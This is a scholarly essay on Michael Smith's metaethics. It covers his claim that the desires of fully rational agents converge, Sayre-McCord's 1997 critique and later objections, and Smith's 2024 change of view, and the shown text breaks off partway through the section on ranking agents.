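# Sayre-McCord's "The Metaethical Problem" and Michael Smith's claim that rational desires converge

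## Smith's account of reasons and rightness, with the case of beer and wine

Metaethics asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) became one of the most discussed books in the field. Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Such reasons are objective, he added, only if the desires of all fully rational agents converge, meaning that these agents would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord criticised the account in "The Metaethical Problem", a review published in *Ethics* in 1997, and Smith replied in the same issue. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith gives up the earlier book's argument for convergence but still defends much of the rest.

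### The moral problem

The title refers to three claims that look plausible one at a time and hard to hold together. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. A judgement such as "it is right that I do this" expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act to be right has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
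3. An agent has motivation to act only when the agent has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are, in David Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

Philosophers call the third claim the Humean theory of motivation. To see the conflict, suppose a woman finds a wallet and judges that it is right to return it. The first claim implies that she has a belief, the second that she has some motivation to return the wallet, and the third that this motivation includes a desire. So her belief guarantees a desire. But if beliefs and desires are distinct states, nothing should guarantee that they occur together, and it should be possible to believe that returning the wallet is right and not care. Smith had already put the difficulty this way in his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989).

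Most theories in metaethics give up one of the three claims. A. J. Ayer and other non-cognitivists give up the first by denying that moral judgements express beliefs. Philippa Foot gave up the second. On her view, morality resembles etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who have no motive to follow them. John McDowell gave up the third by allowing that a belief can motivate without a separate desire. Smith keeps all three and argues that they only appear inconsistent.

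Smith does amend the second claim, because people who are depressed or exhausted may see what is right and have no motivation to do it. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, quotes the amended version from the book, on which someone who judges an act right either is motivated to do it or "is practically irrational". The link between judgement and motivation now holds only for rational agents, so a theory of rationality might explain it.

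### Two kinds of reason

Smith's solution begins with an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is the desire and means-end belief that together explain why someone acts. The woman phones the number in the wallet because she wants the owner to have the wallet back and believes that phoning will achieve this. Smith argues that a motivating reason must include a desire because having such a reason partly consists in having a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit. A desire is a state of that sort, whereas a belief has to fit the world. *The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) points out that the conclusion does not strictly follow from the argument as worded in *The Moral Problem*, but it supplies a valid version with little trouble.

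A normative reason is a consideration that justifies an action. Smith (2004) gives the example of typing on a laptop because collections of essays need an introduction. He adds that a cat is not sophisticated enough to have reasons of this kind. Even in people, a motive can explain an act that nothing justifies. Someone in a perverse mood, for example, may act on a consideration that he himself thinks counts against the act.

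The distinction allows Smith to accept the Humean theory of motivation while rejecting the Humean theory of normative reasons. Bernard Williams defended the latter theory, on which an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own rationally corrected desires, which may differ from anyone else's. Smith's two positions are consistent because, although acting on a normative reason requires a desire, it does not follow that the reason exists because of the desire.

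Smith needs the anti-Humean half because he is a moral rationalist. He holds that if an act is right for agents in certain circumstances, they have a normative reason to do it, whatever they desire. If reasons varied with people's desires, rightness would vary too, and the first of the three claims would fail.

### Full rationality and the adviser

Smith bases his analysis of normative reasons on what he takes to be a platitude: a person has normative reason to act as she would want herself to act if she were fully rational. His account of full rationality begins with three conditions from Williams, which Sobel (1999) sets out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* The agent must have no false beliefs, have all relevant true beliefs, and deliberate correctly. These conditions are demanding. Someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds, though nothing is burning, acts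 sensibly on her evidence but is not fully rational in Smith's sense, because she falsely believes there is a fire.

For Williams, correct deliberation includes reasoning from ends to means, imagining the options properly, and working out what would satisfy a general aim, such as having an entertaining evening. Smith adds that the agent must be free of depression, apathy and similar conditions. More importantly, he requires the agent's desires to form a coherent and unified whole. He thinks this matters far more than imagination, because we gain and lose intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) chiefly by looking for a systematic justification of our desires.

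In passages that Overton (1996) quotes from "Internal Reasons", Smith describes a person who looks over a number of specific desires and asks whether adding a more general one would make the set more coherent. If it would, the new set is rationally preferable to the old, and the person ought to have the new desire. Repeating this often enough could bring what Smith calls "wholesale shifts in our desiderative profile". Smith's model is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, describes the kind of case that suits Smith's view best. Two people each want their own friends to flourish but have no such desire about strangers. They look for a difference between the two groups that would justify this, find none that they are willing to stand by, and both end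 up wanting everyone to flourish.

Smith deliberately leaves what a fully rational agent must want out of the definition, as both Sobel and Hubin stress. If he had included a concern for suffering in the meaning of "rational", all rational agents would share that concern by definition, and their agreement would be uninteresting.

Smith uses a game of squash to explain how the fully rational self bears on the actual one. You have just lost, feel humiliated, and badly want to hit your opponent in the face with your racket. Your fully rational self would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. But if you walked over too, you would hit your opponent. Your fully rational self would therefore want you, in your actual state, to leave the court. So Smith treats the fully rational self as an adviser rather than an example to copy.

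Strandberg doubts that the adviser always gives the right answer. If you were able to shake hands without swinging, but very probably would swing, an adviser who knew the odds would still tell you to leave the court. Yet shaking hands seems to remain the desirable thing to do. This is a fair objection about what is desirable for people with bad tempers. The adviser model matters for the question of convergence, though, because it counts an agent's own psychology among the circumstances on which the advice depends.

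### The analysis of rightness

For Smith, an act is morally right in certain circumstances if and only if we would desire that we do it in those circumstances, if we were fully rational, and the act is "of the appropriate substantive kind". The last condition limits the content of moral reasons. Without it, every reason would be a moral one. Desires that people flourish, or that they receive equal concern and respect, count as moral. Smith thought of non-moral desires as variations on a desire to satisfy whatever intrinsic desires one happens to have. He deliberately left the boundary vague to keep the analysis neutral between utilitarianism and theories that put duties first.

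In the wallet case, the woman's judgement is a belief about what we would all want done in her circumstances if we were fully rational, which is a matter of fact independent of her wishes. Suppose she has this belief but no desire to return the wallet. She then lacks a desire that she believes she would have if her desires were fully informed, coherent and unified, and Smith counts that mismatch as a kind of incoherence. A rational person in her position would therefore have the desire. The desire is still a separate state from the belief, so the account is consistent with the Humean theory of motivation.

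This analysis concerns only concepts. If it works, it shows what would have to be true for an act to be right. Smith is explicit that whether any act meets this condition is a further question, which depends on whether fully rational agents would in fact converge.

### Beer, wine and what has to converge

Ordinary differences of taste seem to refute convergence. One person prefers beer and another wine. Smith grants that neither is misinformed or has incoherent desires, and that no amount of reflection looks likely to bring their preferences together. He also grants that the beer drinker has a reason to get beer and the wine drinker a reason to get wine.

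Smith replies that the preference is itself "a relevant feature of our circumstances". The beer drinker can agree that, if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local wine bar would be a reason for him to go there. The wine drinker can say the same about beer. When fully rational, each wants to drink wine in circumstances that include a preference for wine, and beer in those that include a preference for beer. They share both conditional desires, but order different drinks because their circumstances differ.

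Convergence in this sense concerns what agents want for themselves, from their own point of view. In Sobel's example, if you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome, but our desires do not match in Smith's sense. If each of us wants the cake for himself, our desires do match, although we may quarrel.

On Smith's account, whether and how a preference should count depends on whether fully rational agents would converge on a desire that makes it relevant. A contrast that Sobel takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows why such a test is needed. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it in any situation in which he likes it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. But someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in a situation in which he would want to be. Gibbard calls attitudes of this second kind ideals.

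Sobel concludes that convergence requires fully rational agents to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to agree in their ideals. This goes beyond moral agreement. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, but they don't think others are immoral or irrational for feeling differently. Full convergence would have to settle these differences too. Agents who treated all their preferences as tastes could easily converge on the single desire to satisfy whatever preferences they have, but a Humean about normative reasons could accept that kind of agreement without conceding anything. The beer and wine case therefore answers the objection from taste, but it doesn't help with ideals, where the disagreement that matters for morality lies.

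### Why reasons would require convergence

Smith makes two separate claims about convergence in the book. He says on page 173 that normative reason claims can be true only if fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and on page 187 that we have reason for some confidence that they would. Someone who accepts the first claim and denies the second arrives at an error theory, the view associated with J. L. Mackie that moral judgements are beliefs in a kind of fact that does not exist. A Humean about normative reasons denies the first claim, and so does not need the second to be true.

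One argument for the first claim is that people who argue about reasons take themselves to be arguing about the same thing. If reasons were relative to each person's desires, I would use "reason" to mean a reason for me, and you would use it to mean a reason for you. I could then say that there is a reason to do something, you could deny it, and we might both be right. Sobel replies that two Humeans can disagree about what a third person has reason to do. They are disputing what that person would want after correct deliberation, and at most one of them is right. This reply seems correct to me, but it does not cover reasons that apply to all rational agents as such. Moral rationalism is about reasons of that kind, and Sobel allows that Humeans probably cannot make sense of them.

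Smith's other argument is that without convergence, what I have reason to do would depend on the desires I happened to start with, and that this sort of arbitrariness tends to undermine any normative force a consideration seems to have. His fullest illustration, adapted from an example of Foot's, is in the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues. The citizens of Leningrad fought for their city because they loved it, and they loved it because they grew up there. Someone from Berlin who loves Berlin makes no mistake, and it would be absurd for a Leningrader to disapprove of him. If caring about justice were like loving Leningrad, it would be equally absurd to disapprove of a person who cares only for himself. Smith thinks we cannot accept this and must therefore regard concern for justice as something reason requires.

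The illustration works better for moral reasons than for reasons in general. The Leningraders' love of their city was arbitrary in Smith's sense, but it surely gave them reasons to defend it. Overton similarly says that the argument counts against relative moral reasons but leaves open whether I might have other reasons that are relative to me. Sobel adds that Humeans believe rationally optional desires create reasons, so calling such desires arbitrary restates the disagreement. In 2024 Smith himself remarked that the book had moved from a plausible claim about moral desirability to a claim about desirability in general.

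The worry about arbitrariness also determines how wide convergence has to be. Smith imagines that everyone in the actual world has just one intrinsic desire, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Fully rational versions of these people would agree about everything. But they might all have desired something else, and in a possible world where they did, the moral facts would be different. Morality would then be relative to worlds instead of individuals. Smith therefore needs a necessary convergence, one that includes all possible fully rational agents, whatever desires they start from. As he puts it in the book, "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires".

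### Why Smith expected convergence

Smith's case for the second claim is partly historical. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", truths that reflection alone can establish. Three further points support him. People who dwell on moral disagreement overlook how much they agree, as their shared evaluative vocabulary shows. Disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's ended partly through argument. And some of the remaining disagreement plainly comes from bad reasoning. Smith also shared Derek Parfit's hope that ethics is still at an early stage, having only recently begun to free itself from religion, and may yet reach agreement.

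On Smith's account of rationality, when argument leads people to revise their beliefs about what is desirable, their intrinsic desires change to match, because a mismatch would be incoherent. In the ideal case, everyone would agree about what is desirable and so have the same intrinsic desires.

Sobel finds the historical evidence weak. Much past agreement rested on factual mistakes, or arose among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, or included people who were badly placed to object. A good deal of it also relied on religious authority, which is a problem for the hope Smith shares with Parfit, because if religion held back moral reasoning, agreement reached under its influence is weak evidence of what fully informed people would think. Sobel asks for cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and sound argument. Even many such cases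 would not answer Hubin's objection. Smith's claim is about all possible rational agents, but human beings start out with similar desires and may be naturally inclined to seek consensus, so their agreement could be due to their humanity and owe little to their rationality.

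## Sayre-McCord's 1997 review and Smith's reply

In October 1997 *Ethics* published three long discussions of *The Moral Problem*, by David Brink, David Copp and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, together with an answer from Smith. In that answer, *In Defence of The Moral Problem* (1997, reprinted 2004), Smith says that his book would have been clearer and more convincing if he had read the three articles before writing it. His critics often object to different things, but he finds them more or less agreed on four complaints:

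- The book does not spell out well enough why moral judgements must motivate rational people.
- Its account of the fully rational agent needs more justification.
- So does its claim about what people believe when they believe that they have a reason, or that an act is right.
- It does not make clear how such beliefs could rationally produce desires.

Convergence falls under the complaint about what people believe, rather than being a separate item on this list, because Smith thinks our concept of a reason implies that fully rational agents would agree. The complaint about rationality also matters for convergence, since how far rational agents would agree depends on what rationality requires of them.

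One case illustrates what is at stake in all four. A woman is climbing the steps of a railway station behind a stranger struggling with a heavy suitcase. She believes that her fully rational self would want her to help him, but she has no desire at all to help.

### Why Smith calls her incoherent

Smith had already given his main argument about such people in 1995, in a reply to the philosopher Ingmar Persson that Strandberg quotes at length. It can be illustrated with a second woman on the same steps, who also believes that she would want to help if she had a maximally informed, coherent and unified set of desires, and who does want to help. Smith thinks we can tell, without knowing anything else about the two women, that the second has the more coherent psychology, because the first lacks a desire that she believes she would have if she had such a set. He adds that this holds even if the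 belief is false.

If rationality is at least partly a matter of coherence, the first woman is to that extent irrational.

Smith's argument concerns only the person who has no moral motivation at all. In a later reply to Russ Shafer-Landau, *The Incoherence Argument* (2004), he stresses that moral reasons have to be weighed against other reasons. A woman who is about to miss her train may want to help the stranger and still hurry past him, and Smith does not object to this. Shankar's *Moral Motivation and the Externalist Challenge* similarly separates having a moral motivation from acting on it.

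### Sayre-McCord on the step from belief to desire

In the book, Smith writes that an agent who believes she has a normative reason to do something "rationally should desire" to do it. According to Strandberg, Sayre-McCord argues for a different reading, on which an agent who believes she has a reason to do something will desire to do it if she is rational.

The difference matters when the belief is false. Suppose the man on the steps has stolen the suitcase. The woman's fully rational self would know this and would want her to keep out of it, so her belief that she has a reason to help is mistaken. The book's wording makes it sound as if she ought to want to help a thief because she has made a mistake about him. Sayre-McCord's wording implies only that a rational woman would not have the belief without the desire. She could either come to want to help or give up the belief.

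This makes the claim easier to accept, but it also leaves Smith with more to explain. He holds that beliefs about reasons can rationally produce desires. If the only fault is in combining the belief with indifference, the woman could correct it just as well by talking herself out of the belief. Smith could answer that beliefs have to follow the evidence, and her indifference is no evidence about what she would want if she were fully rational. That seems a good explanation of why she should not drop the belief merely because it is inconvenient, but it does not yet explain why the desire is the rational response to the belief.

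Sayre-McCord also asked about the idea of coherence itself. Strandberg develops the objection and credits him with having raised a similar question. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Smith's account of full rationality requires a person's desires to cohere with one another.
2. If anything is wrong with the woman on the steps, it is a mismatch between her desires and one of her beliefs.
3. An account of how desires cohere with one another does not explain how a desire can cohere with a belief, or why rationality should require it to.
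4. So Smith's account of full rationality does not show that she is irrational.

The objection is awkward for Smith because he himself holds that beliefs have to fit the world and the world has to fit desires. Two beliefs conflict if they cannot both be true, and two desires conflict if nothing could satisfy both. The woman's state involves neither kind of conflict, since it may be true that her fully rational self would want her to help even though she is indifferent. Sayre-McCord had already written about coherence. UNC's *Sayre-McCord Publications* includes a long essay from the previous year on coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and its bearing on moral theory.

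Smith responded at some length, but as Strandberg understands it, the response has more to do with coherence among desires than with coherence between desires and beliefs. If so, it doesn't meet the objection. Smith's comparison of the two women still has some force. Someone who believes that the evidence points conclusively to rain, but does not believe that it will rain, is plainly muddled, even though the evidence could point that way and the weather still stay dry. The woman on the steps seems similarly muddled. But the man who is wrong about the rain has two attitudes of the same kind, and we have a fairly good idea of why beliefs about evidence should govern beliefs about the weather. Smith needs a comparable explanation for desires. Without one, his verdict on the woman is plausible but rests on intuition.

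Smith's argument applies to false beliefs as well as true ones, which creates a further difficulty. Strandberg points out that Smith now seems to demand both that people desire what they would desire if their desires were completely coherent and that they desire what they *believe* they would desire in that case. Strandberg cites Persson, Jonathan Dancy and Sayre-McCord for comparison. The two demands conflict whenever someone is wrong about what she would desire if she were fully rational. If the woman comes to want to help the thief, her desires fit her own beliefs better but are further from those she would have if she were fully rational.

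This conflict is less damaging than it looks. Someone who leaves a building because of a false fire alarm also does well by one standard and badly by another, and nobody concludes that the idea of rationality is confused. Smith can say that full rationality determines what the woman has reason to do, while the other standard measures how well she responds to what she believes about her reasons. But then he can no longer derive both standards from a single account of the fully rational agent, and being able to do so was part of his theory's appeal.

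### The adviser and the indifferent listener

The woman might accept everything Smith says about her fully rational self and still ask why she should care. In "Internal Reasons" (1995), Smith answers by treating that self as an adviser, whose desires concern the woman as she is on these steps, with her present moods and weaknesses. If that self were only an example to follow, she could fairly reply that their situations differ. Smith says that if she shrugs off the adviser's desires, she shows that she is unable to accept good advice, which is a failure of coherence.

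Strandberg thinks this reasoning is circular. Smith wants the link between desires and beliefs about reasons to follow from his analysis of reasons. But in this passage he uses the link to choose the analysis, preferring the adviser to the example because advice connects better with what people want. This is a problem if the link is supposed to rest on the analysis alone, but a smaller one if Smith is only looking for the version of his theory whose parts fit together best, a procedure he accepts for ethics in general.

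Strandberg also doubts that the two desires match. The woman's fully rational self desires *that* she help in a world where she is not fully rational. If the woman took this advice, she would desire *to* help, here and now. The contents of these desires differ in structure, so it is unclear why having the second should cohere with a belief about the first. In ordinary advice, the difference seems easy to overcome. When a friend wants me to see a doctor, taking the advice just means wanting to see one. Still, I can understand a friend's advice without being moved by it, and the dispute is about whether that is always irrational.

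### Indifference to what is right

So far the woman has a belief about her reasons. To extend the argument to moral judgement, Smith adds his moral rationalism, the claim that if helping is right, she has a reason to help. It should follow that if she judges helping to be right but has no desire to help, she is irrational. Externalists deny that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily linked, and Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, lists Sayre-McCord, Brink and Copp as externalists.

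Brink attacks the link between moral judgement and motivation by appealing to the amoralist, who judges that an act is right but is indifferent to it. Shankar reports the externalists' argument that whether such a person has any moral motivation depends on desires she already has. If she can understand that helping is right, reason without error and still not care, then moral judgement does not guarantee motivation even in rational people. Smith doesn't deny that such people exist, but he denies that they are rational, because their desires don't cohere with their beliefs. Pointing to amoralists is therefore not enough to refute him, but his answer to Brink can be no stronger than his argument about coherence.

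In *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), Copp rejects the assumption that a person's reasons match the desires she would have under full rationality. If Copp is right, the woman could have a correct belief about her fully rational self and learn nothing from it about her reasons. Copp also argues that Smith's defence of the link between moral judgement and motivation fails. Sayre-McCord's question about how beliefs and desires cohere would arise even if Smith had analysed reasons correctly.

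Smith has another argument against externalism, which Strandberg describes as his main one and which he defends again in the 1997 reply. Suppose the woman used to think that she owed strangers nothing, and someone persuades her that she was wrong. If she is a good person, her motivation will change along with her judgement. An externalist seemingly has to explain this change by saying that her wish to help the stranger derives from a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people care about the stranger himself, and that caring only about doing what is right is a kind of fetish. He fairly describes what we admire in people, but his argument is less secure, because an externalist can allow that a desire to do what is right leads a person to pay attention to strangers, and that she then comes to care about them for their own sake.

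### What rationality requires of her desires

The complaint about the fully rational agent bears on whether the woman is right to believe that her fully rational self would want her to help. Smith's answer depends on the unity of her desires. If she wants her friends to get help when they need it, seeking unity should lead her, like the two people in Hubin's example, to want the same for strangers.

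This assumes that reason requires unity among desires. Marino (2010), in *Moral Rationalism and the Normative Status of Desiderative Coherence*, argues that it doesn't. Coherent desires are often useful, for instance because they interfere with each other less, and they sometimes have moral value, but having less coherent desires does not make a person irrational. If so, the woman can go on caring about her friends and not about strangers without being irrational. Marino concludes that theories like Smith's cannot use coherence to support moral reasons that hold for everyone. This seems the most serious of the doubts about full rationality, because Smith relies mainly on the search for unity to explain how people with different desires might come to agree.

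Strandberg objects that the meaning of "rational" changes during the argument. In the book, full rationality excludes depression, which can distort a person's imagination or leave her desires in disorder. But the comparison of the two women uses a much weaker standard, which requires only that a person desire what she believes her fully rational self would want. A depressed woman could meet this standard in this case, and want to help the stranger, even if most of her desires were disordered.

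Smith could treat the thinner standard as one part of full rationality, alongside true beliefs and unified desires. This would remove the ambiguity, but it would then be true by definition that a fully rational woman who believes she has a reason to help wants to help. Sayre-McCord's question would become why the definition should include the thinner standard.

### What other rational agents would want

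The woman's belief is about her own fully rational self, but Smith thinks a belief about reasons must be about what all fully rational agents would want. If she has a reason to help the stranger, so does anyone else in the same circumstances, because all fully rational agents would want the same thing done in those circumstances. A Humean about normative reasons will say that the concept of a reason doesn't require this agreement, and that what she herself would want is enough to give her a reason.

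In a 1997 passage that Strandberg quotes, Smith defends the stronger claim by returning to the worry about arbitrariness, now arguing that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". Smith therefore calls the relative conception of reasons incoherent.

This premise is stronger than the one he used in the book, where he said only that arbitrariness "tends to" undermine a consideration's normative significance. With the weaker premise, desires might be an exception, so the argument doesn't establish that reasons require convergence. The argument works with the stronger premise, but that premise needs a defence.

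Everyday examples do not settle the matter. The British custom of driving on the left is arbitrary, yet British drivers have a reason to follow it. Smith can reply that the reason comes from the importance of not killing people, and that the local custom is just one of the circumstances, as a taste for wine is in a wine bar. The crucial case is an intrinsic desire with nothing further behind it. There, Sobel's complaint about the old premise, that it only restates the disagreement, can also be made about the new one. Smith's reply to Sayre-McCord therefore makes his commitment clearer but gives a Humean little new reason to accept it.

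It is also unclear what "the same circumstances" means once the fully rational self is an adviser. Suppose a man with a violent temper is also on the steps, and would probably end up shouting at the stranger if he stopped. His adviser may want him to walk on, while the woman's wants her to stop and help. Strandberg argues that what is right would then depend on people's actual desires, even if all fully rational agents agreed about what each of the two should do. Smith can count the man's temper as part of the man's circumstances, as he did with preferences for beer and wine. Strandberg finds this strained, and thinks it does little to show that moral requirements are independent of what people want. The reply is consistent, but it makes convergence less impressive, because fewer people are ever in the same circumstances when those circumstances include more of their psychology.

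Finally, suppose that convergence fails. The woman's fully rational self would want her to help, but other people's fully rational selves, equally well informed and with equally coherent desires, would want them to walk past if they were in exactly her situation. Smith must then say that she has no normative reason to help. As Sobel reads him, there would be no normative reasons at all, for her or anyone else. Her judgement that helping is right would also be false.

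The charge of incoherence would still apply, because when Smith compares the two women, he mentions only what each believes she herself would want. What anyone else would want makes no difference to the comparison. Even after learning of the disagreement, the indifferent woman would lack a desire that she believes she would have if her desires were fully informed, coherent and unified. By Smith's reasoning, she would be more coherent if she wanted to help. So she would be under rational pressure to acquire a desire that, on his own account, she has no reason to satisfy.

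Smith could avoid this result by saying that a desire is fully rational only if every agent who deliberated correctly would arrive at it, which is one of two interpretations that Sobel considers. The woman's belief about her fully rational self would then be false, and once she realised this, she could remain indifferent without incoherence. But even if she had deliberated without error, her desire could fail to be rational only because of how other people's deliberation turned out. On Sobel's other interpretation, her desire is rational but gives her no reason unless others would share it. A Humean could then accept everything Smith says about her incoherence and add that she does have a reason to help the stranger, though someone else in her place might not.

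## Three later test cases and Smith's change of view

### An ideal of dress

Smith's 1994 theory has a problem if two people could both be fully rational and still want different things done in the same circumstances. Sobel's example of fashionable dress is probably such a case. Suppose Vera and Tom both like good clothes now, and each imagines a future in which they no longer care how they look and own a comfortable tracksuit. Tom treats dress as a matter of taste, so he is happy for his future self to wear the tracksuit. Vera wants her future self to dress well even though she will have stopped caring.

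By Gibbard's test, Tom has a taste and Vera has an ideal, because her preference extends to situations in which she would no longer have it. Smith's treatment of beer and wine works for Tom, whose liking for clothes can count as one of his circumstances. It doesn't work for Vera. She and Tom are imagining the same circumstances, which already include indifference to clothes, yet they want different things for themselves in those circumstances, so full convergence would require one of them to change.

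Agreement about morality would not be enough, because Vera's ideal is what Gibbard calls existential. It is a choice about what kind of person to be, and she does not believe rationality dictates it. Sobel argues that full convergence leaves no room for such ideals. If other fully rational agents did not share Vera's ideal, she would have to lose it on becoming fully rational. If they all shared it, rationality would dictate it, so her belief that it is optional would be false, and a fully rational agent has no false beliefs. But it is hard to find anything in Vera's information or the coherence of her desires that would force her to change.

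Smith could look for agreement at a more general level, since Vera and Tom presumably both want to live well. Sobel replies that very general agreement is easy to find and implies little about morality. He also mentions a more modest position, on which rational agents would agree about right and wrong but differ in other ways. Smith could not adopt this position in 1994, because he thought all normative reasons depended on convergence.

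Smith thought so because he worried about arbitrariness. Sobel replies that this worry restates the disagreement with Humeans, and that people can take rationally optional desires seriously as sources of reasons, since sincere Humeans do. He also objects that, on Smith's view, if perfect deliberators ended up with different desires, none of them would have a reason even to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them.

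The ice cream is not Sobel's best example, because Smith can treat a liking for chocolate as he treats a liking for beer. The example of pain is harder to answer. It seems incredible that my reason to avoid a burn depends on whether every possible rational being would want to avoid burns in my position. Vera's ideal is a similar but less dramatic example, since she seems to have a reason to dress well whether or not Tom has one. Neither example shows that *moral* reasons can exist without convergence, though. Vera makes no demands on Tom, whereas moral requirements are supposed to apply to everyone.

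### The Daleks

In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman (1999) takes up the moral case. The Daleks, villains of the BBC television series *Doctor Who*, care most about conquering territory and exterminating as many non-Daleks as they can. Lenman describes them as brilliant logicians and fantastic chess players who are dangerous because they are so rational. We think what they do is wrong, but no argument of ours is likely to persuade them.

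In the book, Smith argued that disagreement of this sort presupposes convergence. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If one party judges an act right and another judges it not right, at most one of the judgements is true.
2. So at least one of them can be faulted from the rational point of view, because it is false.
3. We expect rational agents to judge truly, and so to converge in their judgements about what is right.
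4. We also expect them to act on those judgements, so a moral requirement is a requirement of reason.

Lenman objects that whether this works depends on what it takes for a moral judgement to be true or false. On an undemanding view, such as Crispin Wright's, moral sentences need only have the form of assertions and some standards for correct use. We can then call the Daleks' judgements false without expecting better reasoning to correct them. On a more demanding view, our disagreement with the Daleks does not alone show that either side's judgement is true or false, since we might be expressing opposed attitudes. Lenman adds that people who argue over whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock really do disagree, and Smith himself does not expect reason to lead them to agree.

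Lenman also denies that moral commitment needs the support Smith wants to give it. I wouldn't mind a medicine that made me lose my taste for Coca-Cola, but I would mind a great deal if it made me willing to betray my friends. Like Gibbard's ideals, moral commitments cover situations in which nobody shares them, including a planet where no one cares about injustice. We might have had different commitments if we had grown up differently, but it does not follow that cruelty would then have been acceptable. So we can condemn the Daleks without supposing that full rationality would change their minds.

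Lenman uses Romeo to show that people can take a rationally optional attitude seriously. Nothing in reason requires Romeo to love Juliet, and learning this would not make him love her any less. The comparison is limited, because Romeo does not think that other men go wrong by failing to love her. Lenman can explain this difference by the wider scope of moral attitudes. But he cannot say that the Daleks have a reason to stop, and he doesn't try to. He thinks that police who use force against someone beyond persuasion owe a justification to the courts, Parliament and the wider community, though it may mean nothing to the person they arrest. A moral rationalist will feel that something is missing, because Lenman has shown that we can oppose the Daleks wholeheartedly without convergence, but not that they have reasons to do as we say.

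Smith might instead deny that the Daleks are fully rational, since they want Daleks to flourish and everyone else to die, and such desires hardly look unified. But a Dalek, unlike the people in Hubin's example, would gladly endorse the distinction it draws between its friends and everyone else. Lenman thinks that any rationalist faces a dilemma here. If rationality requires little more than consistency, morality won't follow from it, and if it requires much more, its definition will already contain the morality it was supposed to support.

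Lenman's last objection assumes that convergence is true. If every starting point leads to the same desires, some agents must end up very far from where they began, and we might be among them. Lenman expects that if the Daleks won the argument, we would reject the requirements of reason rather than take up extermination, and he infers that we are not very interested in those requirements now. Smith could reply that if the Daleks' argument were sound, we would no longer find its conclusion horrifying once we were fully rational. This reply is consistent, but few people would make their opposition to extermination depend on how the argument turned out.

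### Shinger and Shcanlon

In 2024, Smith explains what went wrong by describing two excellent philosophers who are much easier to talk to, Shinger and Shcanlon. Their names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to reach reflective equilibrium, studies the other's premises, and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with the beliefs and desires of a utilitarian, and Shcanlon with those of a contractualist, who thinks, roughly, that acts are wrong if they violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

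In 1994 Smith expected argument to lead such people to agree. But the conclusions people reach by reflective equilibrium are only as credible as the premises they begin with. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, adds that nothing in the method prevents someone from starting with confident but morally unacceptable judgements, or ensures that reflection will remove them. He credits this problem to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). His 2024 article does not mention Sayre-McCord, so it provides no evidence that the 1997 review led to his change of view.

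Smith therefore needs to say which of the two philosophers, if either, is an ideal reasoner. He cannot say that it is the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. On his theory, what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would converge on desiring, so he would already have to know who the ideal reasoners are. G. E. Moore could have given that answer, because he thought that facts about goodness did not depend on anyone's desires.

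Smith had seen the danger in 1994 and tried to avoid it by excluding reasoners who showed group-think or intellectual arrogance. But suppose Shinger dismisses Shcanlon's premises without much hesitation. Whether this is arrogance or good judgement seems to depend on whether the premises deserve to be dismissed, which is the question at issue. Smith now says he never showed how to identify either fault without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have. He calls the book's attempt to vindicate morality "a failure".

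This removes Smith's grounds for thinking that ideal reasoners would agree, though it doesn't prove that they would disagree. Losing those grounds is a problem for him because he still believes that morality requires reasons that apply to everyone. If such reasons depend on convergence and there is no good argument for convergence, moral rationalism starts to look false. Smith accepts that, given only the book's arguments, it is unsurprising that some readers became error theorists.

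### Ranking agents

Smith's new argument begins with the nature of agents rather than with anyone's moral convictions. He takes agents to be what Judith Jarvis Thomson called a goodness-fixing kind, meaning a kind that itself supplies the standard for ranking its members. Parasites, for example, live off hosts, so we can rank them by how well they do that without approving of them. Agents form beliefs about means and use those beliefs to satisfy their intrinsic desires. Even sharks and magpies are agents in this sense. Ideal agents rank highest. They do what they have normative reason to do, and they do so robustly, meaning they would still succeed if things were somewhat different.

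Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept this description while disagreeing about what the reasons are. Smith considers one of their theories better than the other, other things being equal, if it explains at least as much with fewer assumptions or if the ideal agents it describes exercise their capacities more robustly.

Smith first improves the Humean theory by giving its ideal agent self-control, the capacity to bring her desires into line with what she believes she has most reason to do. The mechanism could be as ordinary as pinching oneself when about to act irrationally, if the pain brings one's desires back into order. Smith also uses self-control to give a new answer to a question left over from the 1997 exchange, which was why desires should follow beliefs about reasons. He now says that agents whose desires do so are better agents because they succeed more robustly.

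Smith argues that the Humean's ideal agent is still fragile. Suppose Vera cares only about clothes at thirty and will care only about painting at sixty. On the Humean theory, she may have most reason at thirty to spend the savings she will need for a studio, and so to stop her later self from doing what she will then have most reason to do. Other people can also stop her. If a rival wants to ruin her, she succeeds only if she is stronger than he is or out of his reach.

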